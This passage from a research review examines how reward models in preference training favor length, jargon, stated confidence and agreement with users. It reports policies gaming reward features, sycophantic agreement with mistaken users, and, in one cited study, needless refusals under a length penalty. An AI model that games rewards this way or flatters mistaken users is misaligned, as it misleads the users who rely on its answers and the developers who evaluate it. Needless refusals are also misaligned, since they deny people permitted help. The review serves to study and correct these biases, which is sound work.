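With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer earns 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1, regardless of content. This reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of human annotators, and they may favor length themselves. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were even longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the model reached the target by adding description. When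 they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

The reward models relied on length more than the data justified, and the course of their training suggests why. On most pairs, they never learned to score the two answers very differently. In the few pairs they separated clearly, the longer answer had usually won, and their confident mistakes mostly favored the longer answer. Length is easy to detect and predicts the preferred answer slightly better than chance, whereas judging correctness often takes knowledge that a small model lacks.

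One remedy is to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. On RLCD, this only reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation fell to about zero, but the reward models also became less accurate. The WebGPT model agreed with held-out human choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%, so without length it had learned almost nothing. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the policy trained on the balanced reward beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons, with answers averaging just 148 tokens. Balancing seems to help when the data contain other cues that a reward model can learn.

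### Does length stand for information?

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for length may partly be a preference for information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers prompted to be detailed beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information.

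GPT-4's choices can differ from a human annotator's, though, as one of their own examples shows. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote hundreds of words on context and nuance. GPT-4 chose that answer, but the human voter chose a shorter one.

The shape of the length bias fits fairly well with the idea that longer answers are preferred because they contain more information. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, then levels off, and sometimes dips slightly for very long ones. We would expect this if the first hundred words usually add more information than the fifth hundred. A correction that treats all length as bias can therefore do harm. Lamparth and colleagues report that two such corrections more than doubled a reward model's failures on prompts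 where annotators wanted the longer answer.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Length is only one of the features that make an answer look thorough, and these features tend to occur together in ordinary data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated them with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. The study covered length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Since both versions are rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. In one pair, the plain version stated that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version stated that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

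The study used 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments per pair. It then compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences. The models and the people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

Lists were different because people preferred them nearly as often as the models did. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people on only about one pair in eight. So the models' preference for lists largely reflects a human preference, at least when annotators see the same content in both forms.

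The training data already had a bias in the same direction. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, but the reward models favored jargon far more than people did in the controlled pairs. Across the five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can therefore turn a weak tendency in the data into a strong preference before policy training begins.

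To repair this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. These extra pairs teach a reward model that adding jargon, for example, doesn't make the worse answer the better one. Further training on them reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't favored structure or sycophancy more than people did, so penalizing these features made the models favor them too little.

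Scores on RewardBench, a fixed collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy on the repaired reward models, so it's unclear how much plainer its answers would have been.

### Do reward models penalize uncertainty?

Expressing confidence can also make an answer look better. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding confidence scores to answers from RewardBench. Each answer appeared once with a random score from 7 to 10 and once with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the version with the higher score, even for answers that annotators had rejected. Only the score differed, so this is clean evidence of a bias, although few real answers end with a confidence score.

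Ordinary hedges have a similar effect. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an older public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. Length bias can't explain this ranking, because hedges add words.

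In the human choices behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators apparently penalized doubt more than they rewarded certainty, though the differences were small. But a model that drops its hedges still sounds certain. In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer came with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

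It is less clear whether this makes finished models overconfident. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. Both gave high confidence scores more uniformly afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite. Because these studies compared released models, other differences in training could explain the results. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a recent reward model, its average stated confidence barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.80. Their run was short, but it shows that preference training doesn't always inflate confidence.

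Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One trains the reward model on extra pairs that favor high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a Llama 3 8B policy trained with this reward model was 2.73 points more accurate than one trained with ordinary PPO. Its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, was 6.44 points lower.

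The other repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. Both repairs still rely on the reward model to score good answers higher, so they could teach a model to state high confidence in well-presented mistakes.

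### Stock words and lost variety

The evidence on overused words is more limited. ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" is the best-known case, and *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers human feedback a plausible source. But in its experiment, evaluators seemed to treat "delve" differently from other overused words, perhaps because some people had already learned to associate it with AI. This makes it hard to tell what annotators thought of the word before it became notorious. Some clichés come more directly from training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

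The loss of variety has a better-developed explanation. In a 2025 study summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues report that annotators tend to favor the answer to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. They call this typicality bias. Even a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly would have this bias, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

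The tilting formula shows what such a bias does. Suppose that the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for typical answers. Among equally good answers, the ideal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \eta\alpha}$$

Suppose the base policy tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a pressure of 4, the exponent is 3 and the more common joke's share rises to 77%. At a pressure of 10, the share rises to 92%.

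Some evidence suggests that models lose variety during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, repeated answers all had the same meaning. But supervised fine-tuning can change variety too. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it moved models toward the variety of the training data, whether they started with more or less.

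*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the cause is instruction tuning more generally. When prompted to choose evenly among several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. Typicality bias can't be the full explanation if models also collapse on choices where no option is more typical than another.

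Verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), partly restores variety without training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This works because a model may still be able to describe a range of answers that it no longer produces when asked for one at a time. Other remedies change the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists one method that keeps good but rare answers when choosing preference pairs and another that trains on several valid answers to the same prompt.

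### Taking length out of the reward

Most work on removing unwanted habits has focused on length. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. A more elaborate one, ODIN, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that doesn't, and uses only the second to train the policy. Other researchers have added a length penalty to DPO.

Zhao and colleagues found a nonlinear relation between length and reward, and they object that many of these methods assume a linear one. They train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone, and train the reward model to fit human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. They alternate between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the second can detect any remaining length bias. Using the corrected reward model with best-of-8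 selection and DPO led to less wordy answers and a higher length-adjusted win rate.

Developers of recent reward models have also removed length bias from their training data, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a strong length bias in an older reward model but not in the newer ones it tested, whose developers had trained them to avoid it. Lamparth and colleagues report that the bias has reversed in some leading reward models, so that a correct but wordy mathematical solution more often loses to a short wrong one. The steep length growth in the 2023 experiments is therefore a poor guide to how current reward models behave.

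Whether a correction appears to work also depends on how one measures it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the average magnitude of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the method often strengthened the length preference. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the four recent reward models all ended up favoring shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference. On GSM8K, the same four favored longer answers more strongly than before. A second method, which removes a "length direction" from a reward model's internal activations, reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved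 the selected answers for four of them.

### What happens when length is penalized

Even a penalty that shortens answers as planned can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues call one of these reward bias substitution: when training can no longer raise the reward through one superficial feature, it exploits another. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. From each answer's reward they subtracted

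$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting a 20-token caveat earns 1.6 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is the reward gap at which annotators would choose the better answer 83% of the time.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
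|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but on open questions the model became less accurate. Its stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm and considered the penalty a success. The changes in accuracy and confidence were statistically significant only at $\lambda = 8$, and the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the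 final accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the two biases together. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, which already gives the policy a reason to drop hedges, and a length penalty adds a second reason because hedges take up tokens. This is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the policy gained reward by sounding confident. The rise in confidence also accounts for only 4 of the 19 points by which the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 8$. The other 15 came from the fall in accuracy, and it remains unexplained why shorter answers should be wrong so much more often.

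The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Training without a length penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so the reward model had little length bias to correct and a strong penalty may have been unsuitable. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy trained with a length penalty and a different reward model was prone to needless refusals, and its win rate still declined late in training. The side effect may depend on which other features the reward model overvalues.

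Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove this in general, and a simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose that a reward adds up three features, length, confidence and quality, and that only quality matters. A developer deletes the length term. On a fixed test set, the corrected reward gives the same scores whichever model it will later train. But the effect on the trained model depends on how the features go together in that model's own answers. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the base policy's answers, and $\rho_{LQ}$ the correlation between length and quality. If the features follow a bell curve with a spread of one, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated, then deleting the length term changes the averages in the optimized policy by

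$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\eta\,\rho_{LC}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\eta\,\rho_{LQ}$$

If a base policy's longer answers are more hedged ($\rho_{LC} = -0.5$) and somewhat better ($\rho_{LQ} = 0.3$), the correction at a pressure of 1 raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.3. For another base policy, whose longer answers are mostly padding ($\rho_{LQ} = -0.3$), the same correction raises quality by 0.3. No score on the fixed test set can distinguish the two cases, even with perfect knowledge of which answers are good.

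Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimizing at least two different base policies against a corrected reward, by best-of-N or a short training run. They then recommend measuring the new answers' length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Twelve showed better answers after optimization, but none had measured enough other habits to rule out that the correction had strengthened one of them.

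## Do pairwise preferences make models sycophantic?

Annotators who compare two answers also see the user's message, which often reveals what the user believes. If they tend to choose the answer that shares this belief, a reward model can learn to favor agreement just as it can learn to favor length. The result would be sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery where the user needs correction. Sycophancy is probably the best-known behavior linked to preference training, especially since OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It is harder to measure than length because "Yes, you're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong, so a researcher has to know both what the user believes and whether it is true.

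### The account from 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave the standard account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They ran four tests for sycophancy on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

| Test | What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Claimed to like or dislike a poem, argument or solution | Praised or criticized it accordingly, although the text was the same |
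| Challenge | Replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer | Often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Suggested answer | Proposed a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% in the case of Llama 2 |
| Misattribution | Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

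These assistants are several generations old, and their scores are now of historical interest. The analysis of where the habit came from has lasted better. Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the workers' choices:

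$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature matters when the others are held constant. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, so even the strongest of these preferences was mild.

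Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred these answers to a plain correction 95% of the time. However, the comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the plain corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model. The Claude 2 reward model usually preferred corrections that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

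Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and the misconceptions weren't their own, so the test mainly measured whether laypeople can recognize a persuasive falsehood. Asking more laypeople may not help if they all lack the same knowledge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that if working conditions bias all the raters in the same way, quality control that looks for disagreement among them won't detect it.

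Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the model repeated users' wrong answers and misattributions less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. In another test, they prompted a model to be sycophantic about the hardest misconceptions and used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers. The reward model selected for truth only weakly, since about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

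### Which comparisons can teach agreement?

Shapira and colleagues worked out that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. Some answers will agree and others will correct the mistake. If an annotator compares two answers of the same kind, the choice may teach a reward model something about length or tone, but it can't show whether agreement is better than correction.

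They summarize the annotators' bias on a prompt $x$ with the mixed-pair bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \text{agreeing}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{correcting}} \left[ \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)} \right]$$

$B(x)$ is the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, averaged over the answers that the base policy would give. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so $B(x)$ equals the reward gap.

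An average of log-odds can have a different sign from a count of wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so

$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

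The few heavy losses outweigh the many mild wins, so the average reward for agreement is negative. The reverse can also happen. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 40% of the time and the tenth is persuasive enough to win 99% of the time, agreement loses most comparisons but has an average reward gap of +0.09.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap can be negative with any majority for agreement short of 100%. With large majorities, this is only a theoretical possibility. In a two-group example like the one above, if agreement won 90% of comparisons, the gap could be negative only if the absurd answers had less than one chance in a billion billion of winning. With small majorities, such as those in real preference data, the sign of the gap is much less certain.

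A negative average reward gap also does little to prevent sycophancy. In the first example, optimization soon eliminates the absurd answers, and the plausible ones still score 0.41 above the corrections. If 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user, 46% will do so at a pressure of 2. The negative gap implies that this share should fall, but it does so only at pressures below about 0.1.

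Real annotators' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward model has a gap of −0.07. $B$ is reliable only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

The bias is a preference for whatever the user believes. It can favor users on both sides of a dispute, so a developer can't remove it by including equal numbers of prompts from each side.

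### When annotators write their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favor agreement. Annotators may choose the more supportive answer out of consideration for the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labeling, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labeling by independent annotators.

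They didn't test the conjecture, although it would be fairly simple to have prompt writers and independent annotators judge the same pairs. If they are right, the misconception test would understate the bias of people who hold the misconceptions themselves, because its crowd workers hadn't written the prompts. This matters in practice because some large preference datasets come from users who judge answers to their own questions.

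### What three preference datasets reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that annotators generally prefer agreement. Their main objection is that many studies count agreement as sycophancy, even though users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them.

The researchers, mostly at Meta, used a language model to grade answers. The grader first labeled each claim in the user's message, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and then placed the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader matched people's judgments on about 92% of test items.

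They applied it to 41,783 instances from three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowd workers who imagined that they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website where two models answer the same prompt. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to study differences in values.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
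|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both are equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer is less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in points (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap for inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

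Preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones overall, and much of the difference came from cases where agreement was right. In HH-RLHF, the difference was far larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena fits the older account better, at least on moral questions, because its voters strongly favored answers that validated invalid claims. Community Alignment annotators slightly favored answers that did not.

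All three datasets consist of comparisons, so the format alone doesn't determine whether agreement is rewarded. The datasets differ in their annotators, instructions, prompts and models, and the study can't show which of these caused the different results. The user's attitude also seems to matter. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when the user invited criticism. For invalid claims, the gap was −3.5 when the user invited criticism.

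Annotators also penalized answers that disputed correct claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was 4.1 points less likely than the rejected one to dispute a correct claim. That is good judgment, but a reward model that can't tell whether a claim is correct may learn that contradicting users is bad in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a broader link between agreement and reward.

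The size of the gaps is less certain than their direction. Two other language models, used as graders, also found positive overall gaps in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the measured gaps. The counts also don't control for length or detail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained some models on rubrics but none on these preferences, so the audit can't show what a model would learn from the preferences.

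### Can a small tilt become a strong habit?

The 2.3-point gap looks small partly because it averages over many pairs that can't teach sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, the two answers had the same grade for inappropriate agreement in 84.8% of pairs, and the mixed-pair argument implies that only the remaining 15.2% matter. The answer that wrongly agreed won in 8.8% of all pairs and lost in 6.4%, so its win rate in the pairs that matter was 58%.

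The table below shows the reward gaps implied by the win rates in all three datasets, assuming every mixed pair had the same odds. It also shows the result of applying the tilting formula with those gaps, at a pressure of 5, to a base policy that agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time.

| Dataset | Wrongly agreeing answer wins | Implied reward gap | Share of agreeing answers after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
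| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 56% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 32% |

These figures only illustrate the possible scale, since the calculation ignores variation within each group and attributes the whole tilt to agreement. But a weak signal in the data can still produce a strong habit. The gap for length in WebGPT was 0.23, smaller than the 0.32 here, and training on WebGPT more than doubled the length of answers.

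Inappropriate agreement is much harder for a reward model to detect than length, though, because the model must also detect the user's error. Agreement in general is easier to detect, and when the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. A reward model that learned to favor agreement in general would also favor agreement with mistaken users, even if annotators had preferred agreement mostly when the user was right.

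The effect also depends on the base policy. Sycophancy should grow most on questions the model already answers inconsistently, and hardly at all on those where it reliably states the fact whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues compared answers that agreed with mistaken users with answers that corrected them. The users had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Tone may explain some of this preference, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of answer. On the other prompts, the reward models favored correction, and choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy rarer.

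*One Bias After Another* tested how often five reward models abandon a correct choice when the user suggests a wrong one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rate ranged from 22% to 55%. In one of the models, removing an "agreement direction" from the internal activations lowered the rate on MMLU from 50% to 36% but raised it on school mathematics from 76% to 89%.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, a penalty for agreement that applies only when the user is wrong. The smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from increasing is

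$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agreeing}}[e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correcting}}[e^{\eta r}]}\right\}$$

If every agreeing answer scores 0.32 above every correction, the penalty is also 0.32, which cancels the advantage. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector that recognizes both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it, which is difficult when either is only implied. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the formula in training.

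### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *PRISM-X*, because they trained models on people's preferences and then asked some of the same people to judge the results. Their data came from PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and rated several models' answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They used preferences from these ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. One version learned from everyone's preferences together, and another also learned a short code for each person.

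In 2025, 530 of the participants returned. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned models, the original Llama, and a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The two fine-tuned models scored 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original.

A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10 on four traits. The last column below comes from a regression that included all four traits and answer length.

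| Trait | Change with preference fine-tuning | Rating points per additional point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Taking a clear position | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, and people gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution to the ratings, about 1.1 points for the increase in sycophancy and about 2.2 for the increase in specific content. Flattery therefore seems to have helped the fine-tuned models, but it wasn't the main reason people preferred them.

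Kirk and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which training amplifies traits that people reward, and people then reward the amplified traits. They didn't train on the new ratings, so the cycle's later rounds are hypothetical. Sycophancy and ratings are also only correlated. A conversation that is going well may make both sides more agreeable, and in the human conversations, sycophancy on either side predicted more of it from the other side in the next turn.

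An increase of half a point on a 10-point scale is modest, but it came on top of the preference training that Llama had already received from Meta. The grader used a single scale for excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement, so the result isn't directly comparable with the rates of inappropriate agreement in the Meta study. That study didn't include PRISM, so it's unclear how strong a tilt in the data produced the increase. PRISM's participants judged answers to their own prompts, as the author-coupling conjecture requires, but there were no independent annotators to compare them with.

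### Sycophancy from other sources

Preference training often starts with a model that is already sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues saw this at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Zehr (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks at every major training stage of three open models. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and Zehr concludes that preference training is probably not its main cause.

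This is compatible with the increase in PRISM-X, because reward training amplifies habits that the base policy already has. Inappropriate agreement also varied widely among the 14 released models in the Meta study, from 0.2% of answers for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on messages designed to elicit it. Developers don't disclose enough about their training to explain the difference, but a rate as high as 48% is clearly avoidable.

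Comparisons can also pass on sycophancy that doesn't come from the annotators. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neutral preference data can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which teacher model generated the data. The measure was how often the trained model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, across 1,000 MMLU questions and 11 kinds of objection. Auditing neutral data for agreement with mistaken users would reveal little, so a developer also needs to test the teacher model for sycophancy.

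## Do ratings of single answers teach different habits from comparisons?

A judge who rates one answer has no other answer to compare it with, so the score depends on the judge's personal scale. A scale with only five or seven steps also produces many ties.

Outside the laboratory, users usually rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings come only from users who choose to give them, usually right after reading the answer and before acting on it.

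Most developers train on comparisons, partly because researchers assume that people find relative judgments easier, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a study of six kinds of feedback, points out. But comparisons and ratings are often mixed. Lambert describes a simple method, used for UltraFeedback, that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This means a preference dataset can consist entirely of converted ratings.

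### The same answers, rated and compared

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early direct comparison of the two formats. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated 24,600 answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared 46,500 pairs. Crowd workers judged 500 of the pairs in both formats, with different people for each format. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4 and equal scores counted as a tie.

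| Ratings and comparisons gave | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of GPT-3.5's (the paper's introduction swaps these two figures). Most of the disagreements involved a tie, and reversals, in which the two formats favored different answers, were much rarer.

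Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the joint verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, close to the 63% between human ratings and comparisons on the same measure. Changing the format therefore made about as much difference as changing the annotator, although a joint verdict from three people should be more stable than one person's.

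In a further test, judges saw both answers side by side and scored each on the same 1-to-7 scale. These scores disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Contrast between the answers may have caused some of the disagreement, but noise may have too, since a single rater differed from the average of three others by about one point.

The abstract states that people gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. This claim rests on a small set of written explanations, and the paper's first example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer, story-like answer, and one of them called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". Separate raters gave the longer answer only 2 out of 7 because it broke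 so many rules, and gave the other a 4.

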